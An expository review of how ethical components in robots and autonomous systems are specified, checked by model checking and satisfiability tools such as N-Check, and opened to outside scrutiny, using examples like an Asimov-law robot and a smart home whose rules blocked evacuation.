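# Formal verification and public scrutiny of ethical components in autonomous systems

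## Ethical components and what it means to verify them

An ethical component is the part of an autonomous system (a robot, a vehicle or a software agent) that compares possible actions using ethical rules, then selects, blocks or proposes actions. Its rule set consists of the rules it is meant to follow, with their priorities and exceptions. Researchers have built ethical components, nearly all of them prototypes, for care robots, a smart home, an unmanned aircraft and small laboratory robots. Some of those researchers also use formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a description of the system satisfies a precise statement of what it must do. A system verified this way can still undergo public scrutiny, in which people who did not build it examine the proof, the rules or the behaviour.

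Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, tested a small humanoid robot in a scenario where its owner orders it to go to a dangerous spot and is also walking towards that spot. A second robot stood in for the owner. The first robot moved to cut the walker off and, once the walker had stopped, went on to the dangerous spot as ordered. It followed three laws from Isaac Asimov's science fiction: a robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm; it must obey orders unless they conflict with that law; and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the other two. Bremner and colleagues picked these laws because they are simple and well known, and did not recommend them as a real code of ethics.

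Most robot controllers have three layers. The top layer sets a goal, such as fetching a beer from the fridge. The middle layer breaks the goal into tasks (go to the fridge, open the door), and the bottom layer turns each task into movements. Bremner and colleagues put the ethical component between the middle and bottom layers. It receives candidate tasks from the controller, simulates each one, uses the rules to compare the predicted results, and passes the best task down for the robot to carry out.

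Earlier designs could only veto tasks the controller proposed. Here the controller proposed only walking to one object or another, and neither would have kept the walker out of danger, so a veto would not have helped. The component therefore also generates its own tasks, in this case points where the robot could step into the walker's path.

Keeping the component separate lets engineers verify it without verifying the rest of the controller. The design is still in use. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), a separate subsystem enforces SLEEC rules, which are social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural rules of the form "when this happens, do that, unless an exception applies". The researchers tested it in simulation and on a humanoid robot for rehabilitation support, and enforcement added almost no running time.

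### Which machines have an ethical component

Many machines help or harm people without containing an ethical component. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor distinguished four kinds of ethical agent. An ethical impact agent merely has ethical consequences, as a digital watch does if it gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. Moor's examples are a cash machine that must pay out the right amount and an aircraft device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. An explicit ethical agent applies general ethical rules to the situation at hand, even when the rules conflict. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adult humans do.

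An ethical component makes a machine an explicit ethical agent, though Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allowed that explicit and implicit agents may sometimes differ only in degree. A house hard-wired to sound the alarm in a fire is an implicit agent, while one that weighs its occupants' safety against other concerns before acting is explicit. With enough special conditions added, the hard-wired house starts to resemble the explicit one. Moor also set a fairly high standard for explicit agents, requiring "sensitive determinations" across a variety of situations, and regarded such robots as futuristic. The components that researchers have verified meet this standard only in a limited sense, since they handle a few rules in a narrow setting.

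The usual reason for building explicit ethical reasoning into a machine, given by Dennis and Fisher (2024) in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, is that designers can no longer foresee every situation it will meet, so some of the ethical weighing has to happen while it runs. They add that such a machine is still not a full moral agent. It cannot answer for its own criteria of right and wrong, and whoever develops or deploys it must show that its reasoning is sound.

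### Rules written in advance and rules learned from data

How hard that is to show depends heavily on where the rules come from. Developers can write them before the machine runs (the top-down approach) or have a program extract them from examples (the bottom-up approach).

*Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) gives a very small example of written rules. Its program holds a list of properties, each with a priority, such as 100 for protection of life and 50 for truthfulness. An attacker asks where somebody is. Telling the truth endangers a life and lying violates truthfulness, so the program compares the two actions at the highest priority where they differ and chooses to lie. The exception "lying is allowed when it saves a life" follows from the priorities, so nobody had to write it, and the program can still report that the chosen action was a lie. If two actions violate exactly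 the same properties, the program reports that its rules do not settle the choice.

Some ethical components learn from human judgments. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) cites Delphi, which its developers trained on 1.7 million human annotations of everyday moral situations. Such a system picks up patterns that nobody has to spell out, and written rules tend to capture these patterns poorly. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis et al., 2017) points out that a rule-based system has only the common sense that somebody has coded into it, and that its developers must settle old philosophical disputes more or less by fiat.

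Charisi and colleagues doubt that learning avoids the dispute over moral theory. Somebody has to choose which features of a situation the learning program uses, and including the consequences of an action but not the motive behind it already favors some moral theories over others.

Written rules are clearly easier to verify than trained neural networks because each rule can be read and reasoned about. It is hard to establish why a neural network gave an answer, or whether its next one will be acceptable. Some programs combine the two approaches by learning rules and storing them as explicit statements. Dennis and Fisher note that existing proof methods apply to the resulting rules. Whether the program learned the right rules from its examples is a separate question.

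### What a proof is, and what a counterexample is

Formal verification starts from a specification, a precise statement in a formal language of what the component must always or never do. Engineers often write it in temporal logic, which has symbols for "always" and "eventually", or in deontic logic, the logic of what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. They also need a formal description of the component, which they then prove satisfies the specification.

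A smart home that Dennis and Fisher describe makes a good miniature. Its controller can switch on the lights and can attempt an evacuation. One property its builders wanted is easy to state:

always (fire → evacuation attempt)

In words, whenever there is a fire, the home tries to get people out. The rule set was the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology that, among other things, forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. The builders assigned a value of 10 to the occupants' safety and −1 to having the lights on, because they use electricity.

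If the fire breaks out at night, people can leave only if the lights are on, because they need to see. The plan's total value is still positive (10 − 1 = 9). But the lights have a negative value and are a means to the rescue, so the rule forbids the plan and the home does not evacuate anyone. "Fire, at night" is therefore a counterexample, a concrete case in which the specification fails.

There are two main ways to look for such a case or prove that none exists. One is model checking, in which software searches every state that a model of the system can reach. With two yes-or-no facts, fire and daylight, there are four combinations to check, but with twenty there are more than a million. If the search ends without finding a violation, the property holds throughout the model, which logicians write as M ⊨ φ (the model M satisfies the property φ). If there is a violation, the checker returns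 it so that the engineer can see what went wrong.

A theorem prover is software in which people write a proof and the machine checks each step. The proof derives the property φ from a logical description ψ of the system, written ⊢ ψ ⇒ φ. It doesn't have to enumerate cases, so one proof can cover infinitely many. This usually takes more human labour than enumeration, because somebody has to find the proof.

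Either way, the result is conditional. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, explain that a specification usually guarantees how the system will behave if certain assumptions about its surroundings hold. The assumptions about inputs and surroundings form the environment model. If this model allows situations that cannot occur, verification produces counterexamples that could never happen, and if it excludes situations that can occur, verification misses real ones.

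The environment model is part of the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the proof's conclusion to be reliable. The trusted base also includes the checking tool and any translation between the program and the model being checked. Bremner and colleagues wrote their component in Python but checked a Java model that their software had built from it. For full assurance, they recommended a tool that works directly on the Python code. Computer scientists have argued since the 1970s over how much a proof about a description can establish about a running program.

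### Three questions that a proof can blur together

"The robot's ethics have been formally verified" sounds like one claim. A reader could take it as an answer to any of these:

1. Does the component follow its rules?
2. Are the rules the right ones?
3. Does the whole machine behave as the component decides?

A proof is a very good way to establish whether the component follows its rules. Dennis and Fisher report this kind of proof for the Asimov robot: if the component selects a task that breaks the third law, then every other available task broke the first or the second. The result holds for every combination of inputs in the model, including ones no experimenter would have thought to stage. Dennis and Fisher also say plainly that the proof did not show whether Asimov's ordering of the laws matches what the people concerned want.

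Validation means finding out whether the specification is what those people want. Proof helps only indirectly with this. Drechsler and Plump warn against mistaking a formal ethical model for a proof of "the correct ethics", because two institutions could run the same program with different priorities and get different decisions, each provably consistent with that institution's priorities. Some dilemmas also have no agreed answer to check against.

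A common proposal is to have the people affected read and approve the rules. Dennis and Fisher use the smart home example to argue against relying on this. Each rule looks sensible alone, but the people who wrote them, specialists in this kind of reasoning, had not seen that together the rules would leave a family in a burning house. They also could not agree afterwards on how to fix the problem. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a side effect of the lights, so that it no longer counts as a means to the rescue.

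A concrete scenario with an obvious right answer exposed the problem. The same method was also used to check that an unmanned aircraft making an emergency landing would land on a public road only if no empty field was available. Such scenarios can reveal errors in a rule set, but a rule set that passes them may still be wrong in cases nobody thought of.

The remaining question is whether the rest of the system gives the component an accurate description of the situation. Drechsler and Plump imagine an assistant program that must choose between giving a user the facts and using misleading emotional pressure. Their rules favour the facts, but only if another part of the system has labelled the pressure as manipulation. Otherwise, the component applies the rules correctly to a false description, and the program manipulates the user.

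The Asimov robot has the same weakness. Its simulation assumes that a person walks in a straight line towards some object and does not know which objects are dangerous, so its predictions do not cover people who wander or who know the danger. Bremner and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove that the robot always does the right thing in an unpredictable world, but say one can prove that it acts for the right reasons. For what cannot be proved, engineers use tests, experiments and runtime monitors, which are programs that check the system as it runs and react when a rule or an assumption fails.

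Charisi and colleagues thought it unrealistic to formally verify a complete, complex system because of its learned parts and its size. Nine years later, Farrell and colleagues still call the assurance of autonomous systems unresolved.

### Who else needs an answer

Charisi and colleagues distinguish four groups outside the development team, and each needs to see something different.

Users need to know in advance what the machine will do, and a proof in temporal logic is of little use to them. Users of a care robot might set some of its ethics themselves, such as how much privacy they want, though many will keep the default. The law may fix a driverless car's settings, but a person who has to take the wheel in an emergency still needs to know how the car will act. Charisi and colleagues suggest a "Why did you do that?" button, as well as a way to ask what the robot would do in a given situation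 and watch its internal simulation.

Regulators need to be able to read a machine's rules to establish that they comply with a standard. Charisi and colleagues imagine writing the rules in a standard markup language for ethics and storing them in the robot, accessible to regulators but secure from hackers. In 2017, the standards to compare them with did not yet exist. Charisi and colleagues group accident investigators with regulators, and propose an "ethical black box" to give investigators the record they need. Modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder, it would log the internal states of the ethical reasoning in the moments before an accident.

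Lawyers and ethicists, who may have to argue or testify about an accident involving an autonomous system, need the rules, the recorded data and an explanation of how the component uses them to reach a decision. The explanation is the most likely of the three to cause problems, because manufacturers may regard it as proprietary.

The last group is society at large. Citizens need to understand these machines well enough to decide which ones they want in their lives and to press their representatives accordingly. Charisi and colleagues also hold that a society that wants confidence in driverless cars, for example, should accept some collective responsibility for the ethics built into them.

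A developer's own assurances about all this are not enough. Charisi and colleagues note that developers still looking for investors are tempted to exaggerate a product's abilities, and the misplaced trust that follows can end in disaster. Developers may also keep evidence from outsiders. When Bremner and colleagues wrote, some partly autonomous vehicles already carried data recorders, but the companies let only their own experts see the data. Even a developer with no such motives may miss something, as the smart home's builders did.

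An outside reviewer is a person or body independent of the developer who checks the proof, the rules or the behaviour. In an open test, people outside the developer choose the cases, judge the answers, or both. The developer often provides an assurance case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptable for a stated use. Charisi and colleagues would let the regulator, the manufacturer or the user decide how much confidence is enough, provided that the extent of the checking is clear. An outsider who cannot inspect the checking also has to take the developer's word for its extent.

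## Writing ethical rules that people can read and software can check

Software cannot check whether a care robot follows a principle such as "respect the user's autonomy" until somebody turns the principle into statements about things the robot can detect and do. The people who understand the principle best (ethicists, lawyers, carers and the users themselves) rarely write formal logic, so the statements also have to be close enough to English for them to read and correct.

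### From a principle to a rule

*From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) sets out a procedure for writing such rules. Its example is a robot that helps people dress at home. The robot has cameras, speech recognition and a touch screen, gets fall alerts from the user's smart watch, and can open and close the curtains. It also monitors the user's wellbeing, as a human carer would.

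The participants begin by listing the principles that matter for the job. Townsend and colleagues take seven from the philosopher W. D. Ross, including justice and not harming people, and add others from laws, professional codes and religious customs. They leave the list unranked because they think a principle's importance depends on the situation. For the dressing robot, the list includes autonomy, privacy, benefiting the user and avoiding harm.

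Each principle then gets a proxy, a concrete stand-in for it. Consent and following the user's instructions are both proxies for autonomy. The participants match the proxies with the robot's capabilities, which can change the design as well as the rules. A rule about facial expressions is useless for a robot that can't read faces, but an important rule may be a reason to add a sensor. Some capabilities also raise ethical concerns themselves. For example, a camera-based motion sensor threatens privacy more than an infrared one.

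The participants can combine following instructions with controlling the curtains to form a preliminary rule that the robot opens the curtains when the user tells it to. Then someone points out that the user may be undressed. Autonomy would then conflict with privacy, and the participants have to decide which matters more. They record the decision as an exception, or "defeater": if the user is undressed, the robot leaves the curtains closed and explains why. Exceptions can also have exceptions. In the version of the rule in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026), the robot still opens the curtains for an undressed user who is highly distressed.

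Work on a rule ends when nobody can think of another concern, though others may exist. Townsend and colleagues accept this. A principle that listed every possible circumstance would be too long to use, so the list of exceptions always stays open. Four years later, in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) still considered how to decide when a rule set is sufficient an open problem, and called for formal criteria for stopping.

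The participants may also fail to agree. Townsend and colleagues warn that further discussion can expose a deeper disagreement than anyone suspected, and that people may have to live with some moral conflicts. They claim that the procedure makes the resulting rules legitimate. Calinescu and colleagues conclude that developers should cancel the project, and regard this as a good outcome, if the participants cannot settle on requirements or the robot cannot have the capabilities that its rules need.

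### Reading a SLEEC rule

The SLEEC language gives these rules a fixed form:

```
when trigger and condition then response within time
unless exception then other response
```

The condition, the time limit and the exceptions are optional. A simple curtain rule looks like this:

```
when OpenCurtainRequest then OpenCurtain within 30 minutes
unless underDressed
```

Capitalized names refer to events, which happen at a moment, and lowercase names refer to measures, which the robot can look up at any time, such as the room temperature or whether the user is undressed. A rule can also include an "otherwise" clause, which gives the robot a fallback duty if it misses the rule's deadline.

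The form is easy to read but also easy to misread. "Not OpenCurtain within 30 minutes" forbids opening the curtain at any point in the next 30 minutes, though it might sound like permission to delay opening it. An exception with no response attached only cancels the duty. Under the curtain rule above, the robot doesn't have to open the curtain for an undressed user, but it still may unless someone adds an explicit ban.

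The order of the exceptions matters too. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* follows the usual convention that later exceptions override earlier ones. The curtains therefore open for a highly distressed user even when the user is undressed.

Ordinary logic doesn't capture "unless" very well. Earlier formalizations treated it as "or", so that the rule became "the robot opens the curtains or the user is undressed". This works for one exception, but *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* points out that a rule with two exceptions can be written in two ways that are not equivalent. Let p stand for "the robot opens the curtains" and q and r for the exceptions. The formula p ∨ q ∨ r lets the robot keep the curtains closed if either exception holds, while (p ∨ q) ∧ (p ∨ r) requires both. Neither formula expresses that distress overrides undress.

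A checker can avoid the difficulty by removing "unless" altogether and spelling out the cases. The full curtain rule becomes three rules without exceptions:

- If the user is dressed and not highly distressed, the robot opens the curtains.
- If the user is undressed and not highly distressed, it leaves them closed and explains why.
- If the user is highly distressed, it opens them.

### Five faults in a rule set

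Rules written by people with different concerns often interfere with each other. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) presents N-Check, a method that looks for five faults in such rules. The LEGOS-SLEEC program implements it.

A trace records which events occurred, when they occurred, and what the measures were at the time. L(R) is the set of all traces that break none of the rules in the set R. Each fault is defined as a property of L(R).

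A rule has a *vacuous conflict* if no trace in L(R) triggers it, so once its trigger occurs, the robot is bound to break some rule. Suppose one rule requires the robot to open the curtain within 30 minutes of a request from a dressed user, and another forbids opening it for 40 minutes after any request. The robot must then break one of these rules whenever a dressed user makes a request.

A *situational conflict* is less obvious. The robot can usually obey the rule, but after at least one history in which it has broken no rule, the rule's trigger makes a violation inevitable. Formally, no continuation of that history belongs to L(R).

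A rule r is *redundant* if removing it allows no new behaviour, so that L(R without r) ⊆ L(R). Suppose the robot must signal as soon as a dressed user asks for open curtains, and must open them within 20 minutes of signalling. A rule that it must open them within 30 minutes of the request is then redundant. If the 20-minute limit were changed to 40, the 30-minute rule would no longer be redundant. Redundancy can create a conflict later if someone edits one of the overlapping rules and forgets the other.

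The remaining faults depend on what people want from the robot. A rule set is *too restrictive* for a desirable behaviour D if no permitted trace contains it: L(R) ∩ L(D) = ∅. Suppose the robot must call for support within 10 minutes of a fall and must leave the user within 15 minutes of calling, so it will be gone within 25 minutes of the fall. These rules are too restrictive if the people concerned want the robot to stay with a fallen user for at least half an hour.

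A rule set is *insufficient* against an undesirable behaviour U if some permitted trace contains U, that is, if L(R) ∩ L(U) ≠ ∅. Feng and colleagues illustrate this with the curtain rule and a concern about privacy. The rule's exception cancels the duty to open the curtain but does not forbid opening it, so a robot can expose an undressed user to the street without breaking any rule. (Their formula for the concern describes a dressed user, which must be a slip.)

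To find these faults, LEGOS-SLEEC translates the rules into first-order logic, which can express statements about all events or about some event. The curtain rule becomes a statement that for every request made while the user is not undressed, there is an opening within 30 minutes of the request. A solver then searches for a trace that satisfies a set of such statements. To test whether a rule is redundant, for example, the tool removes the rule, adds a statement that something violates it, and searches for a trace. If there is none, the other rules already guarantee what the removed rule required.

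### The curtain example in minutes

Two of the rules that Feng and colleagues use show how much a situational conflict can depend on timing:

```
when SupportCalled then OpenCurtain within 40 minutes

when OpenCurtainRequest and not underDressed
then not OpenCurtain within 30 minutes
```

As printed, the ban applies to a user who is *not* undressed, which is backwards for a privacy rule. Replacing "not underDressed" with "underDressed" corrects this without changing the timing.

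The robot calls support at minute 1, so it has to open the curtain by minute 41. It still hasn't done so at minute 11, when the user, who is undressed, asks for open curtains. The request starts a ban on opening the curtain that lasts until minute 41. This ban covers all of the 40 − (11 − 1) = 30 minutes the robot has left to open it, so the robot will break a rule whatever it does.

If the user had asked at minute 10, the ban would have ended at minute 40, leaving the robot one minute to open the curtain. If the robot had opened it promptly after the call, the problem would not have arisen. To notice the problem, someone reading the two rules side by side would have to imagine both a slow robot and a request that comes at least ten minutes after the call.

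Situational conflicts are the hardest of the five faults to detect, since the tool has to show that a history exists from which *every* continuation fails. As a shortcut, N-Check looks for a duty whose remaining time is completely covered by bans already in force, or a ban that clashes in the same way with a duty the robot cannot escape. Any conflict it finds this way is real, but it can miss others.

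The conflicts N-Check misses arise from events that haven't happened yet but are bound to. Suppose that at minute 0 the robot must open the curtain within 5 minutes, but not during the first 3, and must also call support within 3 minutes. Calling support bans opening the curtain for the next 5 minutes. Even if the robot calls immediately, the ban lasts until minute 5, so the robot can't open the curtain in time. But at minute 0 the only ban in force ends at minute 3, so N-Check reports no conflict. Feng and colleagues call these transitive conflicts and left them to future work. Passing the check for situational conflicts therefore doesn't prove that a rule set is free of conflicts.

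### How well N-Check worked

Feng and colleagues tried the method on nine systems, including the dressing robot, a home-care robot, a forest-protection drone, a robot arm for factories and a hospital triage system. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote 233 rules for these systems. All eight co-wrote the paper, but other co-authors developed the method. The rule writers first reviewed their rules by hand and agreed on them, then decided which of the faults the tool reported were genuine.

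| Fault | Genuine | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | 0 | 0 |
| Situational conflict | 20 | 0 |
| Redundancy | 8 | 0 |
| Excessive restriction | 2 | 0 |
| Insufficiency | 38 | 6 |
| Total | 68 | 6 |

These figures add up the paper's results for each system. Its abstract gives the total as 62.

The analysis took less than a minute per system on a laptop. It found no vacuous conflicts, probably because the manual review had already removed them. The situational conflicts had survived that review because each involved two or three rules and depended on particular values of two or three of the system's 20 to 33 measures.

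More than half of the genuine faults were insufficiencies, where the rules failed to rule out something that people didn't want. So the most common repair was to add a rule (60% of repairs), followed by refining an existing one (23%). The false alarms were also all insufficiencies, and arose because people had described their concerns too broadly. Participants had to discuss the problems to tell genuine faults from false alarms. For one system, they had to decide whether it was bad at all for patients to disconnect their health sensors.

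The results are encouraging, but they don't show what share of the faults the tool found, because nobody had an independent list of the faults in the 233 rules. The people who judged the output had also written the rules, and there was no control group. The check for insufficiency covers only the concerns that somebody wrote down, so the tool would miss the risk of neighbours seeing in if nobody had listed it.

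### Repairing the rules

After a conflict between rules is found, it still has to be resolved. Calinescu and colleagues work through two ways of doing this for a robot that assists a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments. If the smoke alarm sounds, the robot must call emergency support within 2 minutes. If it finds the user on the floor, it must call within 4 minutes, but if the user does not assent, it must not call for 4 minutes.

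If the user falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm goes off a minute later, the robot must call by minute 3 because of the smoke but must not call before minute 4 because of the refusal. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to 1 minute. This works if the fall comes first, but if the user falls a minute and a half after the alarm and the robot still hasn't called, even a one-minute ban runs past the deadline. They also describe giving the smoke alarm priority while the robot is running, which would resolve the conflict, but the revised rules don't include this.

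The other fault, excessive restriction, is worse. An unconscious person can't assent to anything, so the rule bars the robot from calling for help when it is most needed. In the repaired rule, the ban applies only if the user is responsive and does not assent. This correction adds a requirement that the robot be able to find out whether the user is responsive, for instance by asking "Are you okay?" and watching for a reaction.

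People need to understand what the checker found to make such repairs, but its output can be hard to understand. Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025), in *LEGOS-SLEEC*, report that rule writers had to guess where a typing error was, and that each diagnosis listed every measure at every moment, including irrelevant ones. They added an editor that catches errors, and they limited the diagnoses to relevant details. A philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor tried both versions, and each was faster with the new one. The test was very small, and each person used the two versions on different systems. On one conflict, the doctor using the old version was faster than both people using the new one. Kolyakov and colleagues also put the number of faults in the 233 rules at 40, so the count from 2024 is uncertain.

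Another checker, SLEECVAL, reports a conflict as a string of events and clock ticks. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) uses a language model to turn this output into a plain English explanation with two suggested repairs. Two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology had 25 minutes per task to fix planted faults. Each group resolved two out of four by hand and all four with the language model, one group in half the allowed time and the other using all of it.

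The study measured whether the conflicts were removed, but not whether the new rules were good. This gap is significant because when two rules disagree about calling an ambulance for someone who has fallen, deleting either one will pass the check. A suggested repair is also an ethical recommendation, and people under time pressure may accept it too easily.

Seeing why each rule exists helps a person choose a repair. In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) automatically translate a diagram of people's goals into SLEEC rules, with a link from every rule back to a goal. They tested this on a network of body sensors that monitors a patient's health. The checker found that when a patient withdraws part of their consent during outdoor monitoring, one rule forbids the monitoring to continue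 and another requires it. The links connect this conflict to the goals of respecting the patient's consent and monitoring vital signs, which the people concerned have to weigh against each other.

### The smart home that would not evacuate

All of this improves the rules that people approve. Some advocates of written rules also argue that once the people concerned have approved an explicit set of values and priorities, the system is correct by construction and needs no further verification. Dennis and Fisher offer as a counterexample their smart home, which left its occupants in a fire at night.

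The model is small enough to check by hand. It has four causal rules:

```
lights_on := turn_lights_on
people_can_see := lights_on or daylight
people_leave_house := evacuation_attempt and people_can_see
people_are_safe := people_leave_house or not danger_in_house
```

Having the lights on has a value of −1, people being safe has a value of +10, and everything else counts as 0 here because it has no stated value. The model also lists each action's intended consequence. Turning on the lights is intended to result in the lights being on, and an evacuation attempt is intended to result in people leaving the house.

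The home can turn on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both or do neither. The principle of double effect permits a choice only if it meets five conditions. For the condition about causes, the program uses a "but for" test, in which the lights cause people's safety if people would not be safe with the lights off and everything else unchanged. The table shows how the conditions apply to doing both during a fire at night, on the assumption that the house is dangerous. This assumption is needed because none of the printed rules connects fire with danger.

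| Condition | In this case | Printed model | After the authors' repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The action itself has no negative value | Both actions count as 0 | Passes | Passes |
| 2. No intended consequence has a negative value | "Lights on" is an intended consequence, worth −1 | Fails | Passes |
| 3. Some intended consequence has a positive value | Leaving the house is worth 0; safety is not on the list of intentions | Fails | Fails |
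| 4. No negative consequence is the means to a positive one | The lights (−1) are a cause of safety (+10) | Fails | Passes |
| 5. The total value is positive | 10 − 1 = 9 | Passes | Passes |

Dennis and Fisher blame condition 4, which they say they had not fully grasped when they built the model. But conditions 2 and 3 fail as well. (The printed formula for condition 2 requires a value above zero, while the wording beside it allows zero. The table follows the wording.)

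Condition 3 is the biggest problem. Because the model doesn't include safety as an intended consequence, the home couldn't evacuate anyone even in daylight, when the lights don't matter. At night, none of the four choices is permissible. Even doing nothing fails, because its total value is 0 and condition 5 requires a positive total.

The repair that Dennis and Fisher now favour would make having the lights on neutral and move the −1 to a side effect, the use of electricity. This would satisfy conditions 2 and 4, but condition 3 would still fail until somebody also listed people's safety as an intended consequence of the evacuation attempt. With both changes, the home evacuates by day and by night. The paper's model is simplified, so the original program may already have included that intention.

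The builders' disagreement over how to fix the home is reasonable. Separating the electricity from the lights seems natural, but the same reasoning could excuse almost anything. In a well-known thought experiment, somebody pushes a bystander in front of a runaway trolley to save five people further down the track. One could say that the bystander's body stops the trolley and the death is merely a side effect, yet the principle of double effect is supposed to forbid such acts. Whoever writes the causal rules answers the philosophical question of where to draw the line between a means and its side effects, perhaps without noticing.

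People who approve such a model line by line haven't worked out what the lines imply together, so they aren't approving those implications. Even the version that Dennis and Fisher published in a paper about this kind of oversight fails two conditions that the paper doesn't mention.

Sign-off still matters because, as Townsend and colleagues argue, it makes the choice of rules legitimate, but it can't show what the rules will do.

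### Testing the program and testing the rules

Dennis and Fisher divide verifiable properties into two classes. One class concerns the implementation, meaning whether the program applies its ethical theory correctly. Verifying this often means showing that the program always picks the least bad option according to its theory. Their proof about the Asimov robot is an example. The smart home might well have passed such a test, since its rules required it to refuse to evacuate.

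The other properties test whether the rules are right. For these, people describe a scenario, agree on the correct action and check that the system chooses it. The scenario can be broad enough to cover any fire in the smart home.

A check can also be quite specific. Dennis and Fisher checked that an unmanned aircraft making an emergency landing would prefer an empty field to an empty public road. The aircraft's principles were to avoid harming people, harming animals, damaging itself and damaging property, in that order of importance. The possible landing sites were an empty field, a field with people in it, a field with overhead power lines and an empty public road, and the check covered every combination of them that might be available.

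The distinction matters most when a check fails. If the program breaks its rules, a programmer has to correct the code, and nobody needs to reopen the ethical discussion. If the program follows its rules but gets a scenario wrong, the code may be fine, and the people responsible for the rules have to change them or decide that they were wrong about the scenario.

The five faults fit into this scheme, except that N-Check can't test an implementation because it examines the rules before there is any program. It can find conflicts and redundancies from the rules alone, without anyone saying what is ethically right. To find excessive restriction and insufficiency, it needs people to state what must remain possible and what must never happen, much as Dennis and Fisher's scenarios do. One line stating that the smart home must be able to get people out of a fire at night would have exposed the excessive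 restriction in its rules.

Dennis and Fisher argue that developers can't always collect people's values thoroughly in advance, because some systems may keep learning their users' values after deployment. They suggest that such a system could store what it learns as explicit rules, recheck them against a set of standard scenarios whenever they change, and flag user preferences that seem to conflict with ordinary ethics. Somebody would still have to choose the scenarios and decide the right answer to each.

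## Checking every decision of the component by model checking

Once people agree on the rules, somebody has to show that the component follows them. For the laboratory robot that follows Asimov's laws, the evidence came from demonstrations and model checking.

### Five demonstrations with two robots

Bremner and colleagues used two NAO robots, one with the ethical component and one playing the human, in an arena measuring 3 by 2.5 metres. Object A, which counted as dangerous, and object B, which counted as safe, stood on the far side. The robot playing the human walked at about 2 centimetres a second and the ethical robot at about 4, which gave the ethical robot more time to intervene. Both stopped automatically within half a metre of each other, so the ethical robot could halt the other by getting in its way. Four cameras tracked the robots, and the component re-evaluated its choice about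 once a second.

| Demonstration | The "human" | The robot's goal | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Stands still | A, its own goal | Went to B, because A is dangerous |
| Obedience | Stands still | A, on the human's orders | Went to A |
| Saving the human | Walks towards A | B, its own goal | Blocked the human, then went to B |
| Saving the human and obeying | Walks towards A | A, on the human's orders | Blocked the human, then went to A |
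| Saving the human with extra rules | Walks towards A | B, its own goal | Blocked the human closer to A, then went to B |

The extra rules rank below Asimov's laws and only break ties. While the human is far from danger, the robot prefers an interception point where it will wait a long time, in case its predictions are wrong. Once the human is close to danger, the robot prefers the shortest walk, because it might fall over on the way. The robot met the human on the path when it used these rules, but without them it misjudged the travel times and reached the human from the side.

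Bremner and colleagues also reduced the distance at which a plan counts as too close to danger, from 1.5 metres to 1 metre, because the arena was so small. Under the old limit, the robot would have rejected the later interception point as riskier for itself, and the extra rules would never have taken effect.

Bremner and colleagues describe one trial of each demonstration, which they say is representative of several, and give no success rates. The demonstrations therefore show that the robot can behave this way, but not how reliably it does.

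### Checking choices instead of outcomes

*Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) sets out the general procedure for going beyond such tests. Engineers isolate the part of the system that makes decisions, give it every combination of inputs it could receive, and check what it chooses each time. To draw conclusions about the whole machine, they then add assumptions about its surroundings.

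One of their examples is a robot that searches for survivors after an earthquake. They proved that whenever the robot believes it can leave an area, it believes either that it has found someone or that the area is empty. This holds even if the sensors miss a person under the rubble and the robot wrongly believes the area is empty. Engineers can conclude that the robot finds the person or the area really is empty only if they also assume that the sensors detect every survivor.

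Besides citing the unpredictability of the real world, Fisher and colleagues justify checking choices by comparing the machine to a person. We regard a person as acting safely if they competently use all the information they have to pick the safest option. On this view, it is most important to rule out a machine that *knowingly* chooses something dangerous.

This guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because a robot with bad sensors can still hurt someone even when its ethical component chooses correctly based on the information it has. Fisher and colleagues accept that the accuracy of that information needs a separate analysis.

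### Writing the choice as rules

Model checking works best when the component chooses by applying explicit rules to its beliefs. A belief here is a stored statement, such as "task 2 is available" or "the human is close to danger". Each rule has a condition and an action. The program updates its beliefs, finds the first rule whose condition holds, carries out that rule's action and starts again. Programmers call this the beliefs-desires-intentions style, and Bremner and colleagues wrote BDIPython, a library that supports it in ordinary Python.

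An earlier version of the robot combined all its information about each option into a single score. This was fast, but people found it hard to see why the robot chose one option over another. The method was also poorly suited to model checking, because a score can take infinitely many values and the checker can only handle a finite number of cases.

The newer component compares plans two at a time by how far each keeps the human from danger, how close it brings the robot to its ordered destination, and how far it keeps the robot from danger. On each measure, either one plan is better or the two tie, depending on a threshold. With a threshold of 1.5 metres, plans that leave the human 1.8 and 2.4 metres from danger tie because both exceed the threshold, while a plan that leaves the human 1.2 metres away is better than one that leaves 0.9.

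Plan x then beats plan y if one of these holds:

1. x is better for the human.
2. They tie on that, and x brings the robot closer to its ordered destination.
3. They tie on both, and x is safer for the robot.
4. They tie on all three, and x has the shorter walk (if the human is close to danger) or the longer wait (if not).

The component chooses the plan that beats every other plan. The order of the list makes the robot put human safety before obedience, and obedience before its own safety.

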